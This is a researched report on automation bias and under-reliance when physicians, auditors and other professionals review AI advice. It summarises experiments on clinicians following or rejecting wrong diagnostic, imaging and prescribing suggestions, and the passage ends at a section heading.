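# Can Experts Still Check the Machine? Automation Bias and the Professional Review of AI Advice

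## What does a professional do when checking a machine's advice?

In professional review of automated advice, a licensed person such as a physician, lawyer or auditor checks a computer system's output and decides whether to act on it. Software now suggests diagnoses, warns about prescriptions, drafts court filings and estimates the value of a company's assets, but in each of these fields a licensed person still has to sign. Psychologists began studying how well people check such output in the 1990s, starting with aircraft cockpits. Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine.

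For example, a cardiologist might have to report whether a 77-year-old patient's aortic valve has narrowed severely, which would be grounds for considering a new valve. An ultrasound scan of the heart shows that the valve opening measures 0.8 square centimetres, which is small enough to count as severe. But the pressure difference across the valve is only 22 millimetres of mercury, and a severe case usually shows 40 or more. Next to these measurements, the screen shows a program's assessment that severe disease is highly probable. The cardiologist can accept this and report a severe narrowing, change it (say, by reporting a borderline case and ordering a stress test), or reject it and report a moderate narrowing.

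In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists assessed 200 scans, 53 of them of this awkward kind. Experts had classed 100 of the 200 as severe. The program flagged all 100, along with 18 of the 50 moderate cases. The cardiologists identified 79.4% of the severe cases on their own and 83.8% when they could see the program's output, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The program had correctly flagged every severe case they missed, so they repeatedly rejected a right answer they had been shown. Playford and colleagues developed the program themselves and tested it on selected cases, so it may not catch every severe case in an ordinary clinic.

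This report calls a person in the cardiologist's position a reviewer, and a decision to reject or change the machine's output an override. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer, in which the clinician makes the final check on an existing diagnosis or letter instead of producing one from scratch.

### The software and the signature

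Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, so a textbook on a screen does not qualify. An older definition by Wyatt and Spiegelhalter, repeated in *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics*, requires the software to combine at least two facts about the patient. Early examples include a program in Leeds for diagnosing abdominal pain, MYCIN, which applied hand-written if-then rules to infections, and the alert system HELP. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* dates the first computer systems to the 1970s and describes them as slow, poorly connected to other systems and often confined to universities. Today's systems are often built into the electronic health record and the ordering system, so a physician who prescribes two drugs that interact sees a warning without asking for one.

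Language models widen the range of advice again, since a physician can describe a whole case in ordinary prose and receive a list of possible diagnoses with arguments for each. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that a laboratory analyser supplies a number for the physician to interpret, whereas current AI systems supply the interpretation itself. Physicians can check a potassium level mostly by asking whether the sample was good, but to check a diagnosis they have to assess the reasoning behind it.

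State medical boards, the licensing bodies for American physicians, decide who may practise and can restrict or withdraw that permission, as a commentary on JD Supra notes. In April 2024 delegates of their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted the policy *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The policy does not bind the individual boards, but in the passage Law360 quoted, "failure to apply human judgment to any output of AI" violates a physician's professional duties. The World Medical Association's statement on AI in medical care likewise treats the physician as the final decision-maker, who keeps ultimate clinical responsibility.

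A physician who signs a report adopts its content as a professional judgement and is responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft, though the detailed legal duties differ by country and profession. The signature does not show how the physician checked the report. It is the same whether a cardiologist spent six minutes on the scan or glanced at the program's output.

### Automation bias and related errors

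Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an example from a hospital. A physician had ordered Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug, and the patient's medication record listed it correctly. The nurse who went to fetch it noticed that the automated dispensing cabinet's screen disagreed with the record but assumed the screen was right, and the patient received 300 milligrams of diltiazem, a heart drug. The staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

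The nurse made a commission error, which means following automated advice that is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, created opportunities for both errors in a simulated prescribing system for medical students. In the scenarios with faulty software, one of the listed medicines was dangerous for the patient but raised no alert, so a student who prescribed it made an omission error. Another was safe but raised an alert, and a student who withheld it made a commission error. The students had a standard drug reference throughout and were instructed to double-check against it. Language models can lead to the same mistakes in new ways. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease consultations, gives the example of a physician who follows a model's advice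 and starts HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection, a fungal disease.

Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it is worst when the system is usually right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a hypothetical case in which a program with a good record of estimating cancer risk receives an image unlike those it was trained on and reports a low risk of malignancy without any warning. The busy clinician has stopped questioning such results and considers no alternative. Automation bias overlaps a good deal with complacency, but it concerns what the person decides rather than how closely they watch the system. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that attention plays the central part in each, and that both occur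 in experts as well as novices.

Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting correct automated advice. The cardiologists who left severe valve disease unreported even though the correct flag was in view are an example. Under-reliance tends to be discussed less than automation bias, perhaps because a physician who trusts their own eyes over a computer looks conscientious, even when they miss a patient's disease.

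The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In a study first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots trained on screen-based "glass" cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they handled the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which suggests that reviewers' own accounts of their checking may be unreliable.

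In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka measured the two kinds of error directly. Eighty students handled 100 events in a simplified flight task, half of them with a monitoring aid and half without. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though Skitka's team had told them that the aid could err and that their gauges never did. Underestimating the aid evidently did not stop them from following it, since they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

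### Three ways to check

A reviewer can check a machine's advice in three ways. The first is to redo the work, for example by reading the scan afresh, reaching a diagnosis and comparing it with the machine's. The second is to inspect the reasoning to see whether the data, assumptions and steps support the conclusion. The third is to test the result against something independent of both the machine and the reviewer, such as a biopsy, a drug reference or the later course of the patient's illness.

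Auditors have written rules for the same three methods. An auditor often has to check an estimate made by the company under audit, such as how much its customers will fail to pay. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, a standard of the US audit regulator, the auditor must test the company's process, develop an independent expectation, or compare the estimate with later events, alone or in combination. The standard also describes the weak points of each method, and these apply fairly well to medicine.

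Redoing the work takes as much effort as doing it without the system, and the check is only as good as the reviewer's unaided performance. The second attempt must also be independent of the first. An auditor who builds an expectation from the company's own data must first test those data. Similarly, if a physician re-diagnoses a patient from a chart summary written by the same AI, whatever the summary left out is missing from both diagnoses. Seeing the answer first also weakens the check. In *Audit Focus*, staff at the audit regulator PCAOB warn that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it.

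A reviewer can inspect a system's reasoning only if the system shows it, and many systems output only a score. A language model does write out an argument, but the argument can be fluent and the conclusion wrong. A reviewer who checks the argument's logic without opening the patient's record has not checked whether it fits the patient. Independent tests avoid most of these problems, but they may be expensive, risky for the patient or late. *AS 2501* tells auditors to ask whether a later event reflects conditions on the date of the estimate. Similarly, a tumour that appears two years after a clear scan may or may not have been detectable when the scan was taken.

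How long a check takes depends on the claim being checked. Suppose a language model drafts a legal brief and cites a court decision. Finding a decision that supports the argument might have taken a lawyer an afternoon, while confirming that the cited one exists takes a minute. Confirming that no better authority supports the other side takes another afternoon.

The prescribing experiment has the same asymmetry. When an alert appears, it names a drug and a danger, so the student can look up that one claim. Without an alert, the student has to search for conflicts among all the facts about the patient and the medicines. The harder scenarios contained 17 such facts, any two of which might conflict, making 136 possible pairs; the easier ones contained six facts and 15 pairs. Most pairs are harmless, and an experienced prescriber can dismiss them at a glance, but in principle, confirming that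 no alert was needed means redoing the whole check. Omission errors therefore often take more work to guard against.

Checking a diagnosis made from an image can take as much work as making it, because the evidence for "nothing suspicious here" is the entire image. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the experimental literature in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically when the task was diagnosis and verifying the advice was complex. That fits the idea that people stop checking when checking takes a lot of work, but only loosely, because students in the prescribing experiment showed no more bias in the scenarios with 17 facts than in those with six.

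### Two standards of success

A hospital can use two standards to judge whether its reviewers help. The first is that the reviewer and the machine together should do better than the machine alone. The second, which is less demanding in most settings, is that they should do at least as well as the unaided human. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) sets out both standards and reports an experiment with heart sounds in which physicians failed each of them at different moments.

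A physician who reviews a machine's advice can do better than they would alone but worse than the machine, or the reverse. Suppose a machine diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a physician working alone gets 75 right. When reviewing the machine's output, the physician corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes but also overrides 12 of its 90 correct answers, so together they get 90 + 4 − 12 = 82 right. That is better than the physician alone, but the patients would have done better with the machine alone. Now suppose the machine gets only 50 right, and the physician corrects 20 of its 50 mistakes and overrides 5 of its correct answers. Together they get 65 right, which is better than the machine alone, but the physician would have got 75 right working alone.

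| Correct out of 100 | Machine alone | Physician alone | Physician reviewing machine | Beats the machine? | At least equals the unaided physician? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine | 90 | 75 | 82 | No | Yes |
| Failing machine | 50 | 75 | 65 | Yes | No |

A reviewer meets the first standard if they correct more answers than they spoil. In Skitka's flight task, the aid was right on 88 of 100 events. Students using it corrected about 5.6 of its 12 errors but got about 5.0 of the other 88 events wrong, for a final score of 88.7. Students without the aid scored 83.7. Both standards can therefore be met, but the students using the aid beat the aid alone by less than one event in 100.

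In medicine, the gap between a professional using a machine and the machine alone can be much wider. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians using the model did slightly better than those without it, but scored 16 points lower than the model alone.

This seems to be the usual pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It defines "augmentation" as improving on the human alone and "synergy" as improving on the better of human and AI. When the AI is the stronger of the two, synergy means improving on the AI alone. The paper reports differences in standard deviations to put scores from different tasks on one scale. On average, pairs beat humans alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner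 by 0.35. The second figure rests on far fewer results (171, against 1,955 for the first) because most experimenters never measured the AI by itself. Results also varied so much between studies that the averages predict little about any one clinic.

Which standard a hospital should apply depends on what would happen without the review. The second standard is relevant if the alternative is a physician with no software, and it also protects patients when the software breaks. If the alternative is unreviewed software, only meeting the first standard shows that the reviewer makes the diagnoses more accurate. A rule that requires a physician's signature on every output may have other justifications, such as giving the patient somebody to hold responsible, but a physician and software that together only match the unaided physician do not show that the signature makes the output safer.

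## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice about a test, an image or a prescription?

Researchers can't easily count how many software mistakes clinicians catch in ordinary practice, because the mistakes are fairly rare and people often recognise them late or never. Most researchers therefore give clinicians cases with known answers, attach wrong advice to some of the cases and measure how often clinicians follow it. Reported rates range from about one case in twenty to four in five. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers set up the task and what they counted.

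### Diagnostic programs and heart tracings

In the 1990s the advice came from expert systems, programs that matched a patient's findings against a hand-built store of medical knowledge. Friedman and colleagues tested two of them, ILIAD and QMR, in *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (1999). In the study, 216 medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and faculty physicians read difficult cases, listed possible diagnoses, consulted one of the programs and revised their lists. The right diagnosis appeared on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards, and students gained more than faculty.

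Most clinicians are more familiar with computer advice on electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), because the recording machine often prints its own interpretation on the tracing. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, had residents read tracings with and without this printout. The residents got 48.9% of the findings right on their own and 55.4% with the printout. When the printout was wrong, they agreed with it 67.7% of the time. But they reached the same wrong conclusion 34.6% of the time without seeing it, so the printout accounts for only about half of the agreement.

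*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) reports a similar pattern. Proposed diagnoses raised readers' accuracy overall, but a single wrong proposal lowered it substantially. Readers' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right.

Wrong advice can also change what doctors do without changing how they read an ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, residents who saw a mistaken computer reading interpreted the ECG much as other residents did. Yet 30% of them recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who had not seen the reading. Researchers who scored only the interpretations would have missed this effect. The experiment used only one ECG.

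Some evidence also comes from real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 primary-care patients in a Swedish region whom the computer had diagnosed with one of these heart-rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. Physicians failed to correct 36 of these errors (40%), and 12 patients received anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, that they did not need. *Black Box Warning* cites another study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. The Swedish researchers reconstructed decisions from patient records, but the physicians were doing their normal work with a program that was right in 91% of these diagnoses, conditions that few laboratory experiments can match.

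### Mammograms, prescriptions and the average

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi and colleagues, 2004) examined the use of CAD, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, with images chosen because the software had often failed on them. Readers who used the software recognised 21% of the cancers it had left unmarked, while a comparable group without it recognised 46%.

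In their prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues gave each of the 120 students three scenarios without software, three with correct alerts and three with faulty ones. Without software, the students missed the dangerous prescription 49.1% of the time. Correct alerts cut this rate to 8.3%, but it rose to 77.8% when the software failed to raise an alert. False alerts had a larger effect, with students withholding a safe drug 64.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% without software.

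The same figures help explain how a tool can mislead people and still help them on average. Per 100 dangerous prescriptions, correct alerts prevented about 41 errors and missing alerts caused about 29. If the software misses a share *p* of the dangerous prescriptions, it reduces omission errors overall as long as 41 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 29 × *p*, which holds until *p* reaches about 0.59. Software that missed half of the dangerous prescriptions would still have left these students with fewer omission errors than no software, assuming they followed it just as readily. This calculation leaves out false alerts.

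Practising doctors also became more accurate on average after seeing advice. In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012), 26 British general practitioners chose prescriptions for 20 scenarios, saw advice that was wrong 30% of the time, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of the 520 cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%.

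Goddard also published a systematic review that year with Roudsari and Wyatt, *Automation bias*, which covered 74 papers from medicine, aviation and other fields. They found that people changed a right decision to a wrong one after consulting a system in 6% to 11% of cases. In a small group of clinical studies that they pooled, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). At that rate, clinicians who would get 40 of 100 cases wrong unaided would get about 50 wrong if the advice were wrong on all 100. They concluded that automation bias is "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields", a passage quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*.

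It is easier to accept that the effect exists than to accept any single estimate of its size. In the students' prescribing experiment, the risk ratio was about 1.6 for missing a dangerous drug and almost 9 for withholding a safe one. The second ratio was so high mainly because students rarely withheld safe drugs without a false alert. A pooled ratio is of little use for judging a particular tool unless one also knows how often its users would have been wrong without it.

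Large trials have also found gains from AI support. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths and in 40.4% without it.

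Automation bias can persist even when AI improves accuracy. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. That amounts to fewer than two mistakes per 100 readings, compared with a net gain of about nine correct readings. A hospital would probably want this tool, even though clinicians would misread some patients' scans because of it.

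### Wrong suggestions in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists with different amounts of experience handle wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. It was right on the first ten, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

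| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' scale for this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

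The radiologists always had a suggestion when they read the mammograms, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by wrong suggestions from the help given by right ones. The very experienced group was 37 percentage points more accurate with right suggestions than with wrong ones. If they would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly alone, for instance, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 points and right ones raised it by about 17.

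The system was also simulated, and the researchers chose where it went wrong, so its mistakes can fall on images that a radiologist would otherwise find easy. Real programs tend to fail on unusual or ambiguous images, which may be hard for the radiologist too, so real mistakes could be harder to catch than these were. However, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and radiologists may take more care when it does.

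The high error rate also makes the result hard to apply to a clinic. It exaggerates how much the bias lowers overall accuracy. If the very experienced radiologists kept the accuracy in the table, they would rate 71% of mammograms correctly with a system that was wrong 30% of the time, and 80% with a system that was wrong 5% of the time. But the high error rate may also understate how readily they would follow any one mistake, since people who see frequent errors have reason to be suspicious. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, which seems about right for the exact percentages.

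*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found a drop of similar size with a real commercial system. Ten readers from the British health service's breast-screening programme, half of them with at least 14 years of experience, assessed 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with AI. The test set deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with AI.

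The AI's false alarms did not make readers less accurate. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whom six of the ten readers would have recalled for more tests without AI. Only two would have recalled her with AI, although the screen showed three false marks. The AI had given these marks suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, so the low scores may have reassured the readers.

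The missed cancers fit Alberdi's result from two decades earlier, when the software was much cruder. But the readers in the newer study always worked unaided first, so the order of the sessions could partly explain the change in performance. The paper also describes the study as a pilot and advises caution in interpreting the results.

### Surgeons, radiographers and autism referrals

Morais, Godbole and colleagues showed 19 surgeons still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, on which a mock AI proposed where to cut. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong proposals (60.6%) and 76.9% of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was 65.4%. The experiment was published in *Surgical Endoscopy* and is summarised in a newsletter item, STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026).

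These figures imply that about 160 proposals were right and about 31% were wrong, and that the surgeons rejected 28 wrong proposals and about 37 right ones. Had they accepted every proposal, they would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than they were after review. This comparison understates the value of their review, because it counts both kinds of error equally and making an unsafe cut is worse than rejecting a safe one. Still, it suggests that the surgeons had trouble telling safe cuts from unsafe ones on a still image.

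Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also report on them. The participants looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no verdict. The AI was a real system that had done well in the laboratory but got only 12 of these 21 examinations right.

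When the AI was wrong, its feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, their accuracy rose by 13.0 and 14.7 points, respectively. The test conditions were poor, and many participants used a phone. Before seeing the feedback, participants were right only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence of how professionals perform at a proper workstation.

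In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), Leroy, Lee and colleagues asked 21 clinicians to decide from real records whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. For half of the cases, software underlined relevant behaviours in the record and suggested a conclusion. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees got all four of their decisions wrong, while clinicians who had finished their training got four of their six decisions right (67%). This comparison rests on only ten decisions, and two different decisions by trainees would have raised their score to 50%.

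### Clinicians who rarely changed their minds

In other experiments, clinicians mostly ignored the AI. Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience. They classified images of skin lesions, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist took the AI's advice in only 139 (10%). In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 (86%).

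The dermatologists clearly resisted wrong advice, but they seem to have resisted almost all advice. They gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, slightly more often than they corrected a wrong one (10%). On Küper's broader measure of reliance, they relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice. Their accuracy improved by about one percentage point with AI support.

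Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, found much the same in six diagnostic tasks with more than 300 medical professionals. The participants recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI that was correct about 80% of the time in most tasks, and gave a final answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they adopted it in 28% of cases. After correct advice, participants who had started with a wrong diagnosis were about twice as likely to keep it as to correct it. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was more common and more harmful than automation bias, and they object to the usual focus on the latter.

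### Why the rates differ so much

The researchers counted different things, and this alone makes some of the results look further apart than they are.

| Reviewers | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 general practitioners | Right answers changed to wrong ones, out of all cases | 5.2% |
| 223 dermatologists | Right answers changed to wrong ones, out of cases where only the AI was wrong | 14.4% |
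| 19 surgeons | Wrong proposals accepted | 60.6% |
| 10 mammography readers | Cancers missed after the AI had missed them | 61% (29% unaided) |
| 120 medical students | Safe drugs withheld after a false alert | 64.3% (7.4% unaided) |
| 27 radiologists | Wrong ratings after a wrong suggestion | 54.5% to 80.2%, by experience |

The rate at which the general practitioners switched from a right answer to a wrong one depends on which cases are counted. It is 5.2% of all 520 cases, or about 27 switches, but the advice was right in 364 of those cases. If all the switches followed wrong advice, the rate is 17% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. The doctors had started with a wrong answer in about half of the cases, so a doctor who was right received wrong advice in only about 79 cases. The doctor switched in about 34% of these.

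When clinicians answer before seeing the advice, researchers can tell those who were talked out of a right answer from those who would have been wrong anyway. Otherwise, researchers need a comparison with clinicians working without advice, which the experiment with 27 radiologists did not have. Answering first may also change the final decision, because people tend to defend an answer they have already given. Some designers deliberately make people commit to a judgement before showing them the system's advice, a technique called cognitive forcing.

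The general practitioners, radiographers and dermatologists all answered before seeing the advice, and wrong advice seems to have swayed them less than it swayed the students who received drug alerts. But they also did different work, so answering first may not fully explain the result.

How often clinicians adopt the AI's answer also depends on the task. Cabitza and colleagues used the same procedure and similarly accurate advice for knee scans and spinal X-rays. Radiologists reading knee scans adopted the AI's answer in 13% of disagreements, while orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays did so in 44%. Only seven specialists read the spinal X-rays, so part of the gap may reflect those individuals. Goddard found that doctors switched more or less often depending on the difficulty of the case, their confidence in their first answer and their trust in the particular system.

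A system's error rate should also matter, because people should trust a system less after seeing it fail. The radiographers' trust did fall, from about 4 out of 5 at the start to a little over 3 at the end. But frequent errors offer limited protection if reviewers can't see them, and a missed cancer looks the same as a correct negative result to a reader who isn't told about it afterwards. In the commercial mammography study, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, yet readers using it caught far fewer of the 14 cancers it had missed than they had caught unaided.

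Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, though part of the benefit may come from a general reluctance to take advice. The more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, which protects against wrong advice but also leads to ignoring right advice. In the autism experiment, fully trained clinicians resisted wrong suggestions better than trainees did, but when the software was right, they were right less often (56% against 69% for trainees). Goddard found that less experienced doctors changed their answers more often but did not have a higher rate of automation bias.

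The results for radiographers are more encouraging. Qualified radiographers reported changing their minds after the AI's verdict 19.3% of the time and students 32.7%, yet the qualified group's accuracy rose slightly more after right advice and fell less after wrong advice. They seem to have judged better when to follow the AI, although the difference in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance. In mammography, after wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as inexperienced ones, but most of their ratings were still wrong.

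## Do physicians notice when a language model is wrong or a system starts to fail?

In most of these experiments the software's advice was brief, such as a mark on an image or a drug alert. A language model can also argue for its diagnosis, which gives the physician more to check but may make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. The software in the experiments also failed at a fairly steady rate, whereas a real system may work well for months and then deteriorate, for instance when the mix of patients changes or the incoming data are faulty. Researchers have recently tested clinicians in both situations.

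### Planted errors in GPT-4o's advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of fictitious patients). They could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with their usual reference sources. For 22 physicians, chosen at random, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The other 22 saw the recommendations unaltered.

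Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% of the time with planted errors, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

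These averages include the three vignettes on which both groups saw unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three would be twice as wide, at about 28 points for the overall score and 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted GPT-4o. Physicians who read a wrong recommendation were therefore probably misled more often than the averages suggest.

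Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that physicians still made many errors after it. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists two groups, both with access to the model. Without a third group working alone, the trial can't show whether physicians did worse with partly wrong advice than they would have with none. The researchers have since tested nudges to reduce automation bias on 72 AI-trained physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

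### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. A mistaken referral letter from another doctor might have lowered the scores just as much. Both groups in the trial received advice from the same model, so the comparison shows the effect of wrong advice relative to right advice, but not whether physicians defer to a machine more than they would to a person.

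A hospital that relies on physicians to catch a model's errors has a problem if they let the errors through, whatever the psychological reason. The reason matters more when choosing a remedy. If physicians place special faith in computers, teaching them how computers fail should help. If they latch on to plausible suggestions from any source, such teaching may achieve little, and it might be better to change when they see the suggestion or how they search for evidence against it.

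Separating the two explanations requires giving physicians identical wrong advice and telling some of them that it came from a colleague. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Do as AI say*, several years before the trial. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and the others read that it came from a radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. The instructions described both in the same words, as performing on a par with experts in the field.

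Radiologists and other physicians were both much less accurate when the advice was wrong. Of the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, as did 42% of the other physicians. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed it came from an AI, but labeling it as AI advice made no significant difference to either group's accuracy.

This supports the objection but doesn't quite settle it. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the labels. Among non-radiologists, the difference came fairly close to significance (p = 0.08). Physicians also had less experience with capable AI in 2021 than they do now, and their opinion of it may have changed. In a follow-up that used only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*,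 physicians rated the advice more highly when they thought it came from an AI.

Whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a person also seems to matter little outside medicine. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) had 46 lay people look for fractures on X-rays. Participants agreed with the advice equally often whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from other people, although they took 90 milliseconds longer with the AI label. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, a study of hiring decisions, also reports little sign of a general preference for either source.

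Comparing labels keeps the wording of the advice the same, but in practice a language model doesn't write like a colleague. It can produce a long argument for a wrong diagnosis and respond to every follow-up question. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined this with people who weren't clinicians. Participants answered science and logic questions, discussed some of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. Language models persuaded them 83% of the time, and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants with no special expertise, so the gap may reflect better arguments as much as trust in machines.

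In another of their experiments, the last question was always one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. When a language model argued for the wrong answer in conversation, 42% of participants changed their minds, compared with 17% when a one-line message stated the same wrong answer. The arguments, or at least the conversation, evidently accounted for much of the effect.

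It is less clear that this applies to physicians. Sánchez calls the concern that fluent language worsens automation bias plausible, but found no study that tested it directly. A study in *Nature Medicine*, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, comes closer to a direct test. Nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with help from an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. When the AI was wrong, its explanations reduced lay people's accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

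That result is hard to reconcile with the trial in Pakistan. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since a physician can immediately compare a claim about a skin lesion with the picture. Küper's dermatologists, who also judged skin images, resisted wrong advice too. To catch an error in a written diagnosis, a physician may have to remember how the disease usually presents and notice that something is missing. The order of events may also matter, since physicians in the skin study deferred noticeably more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion.

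### A system that gets worse

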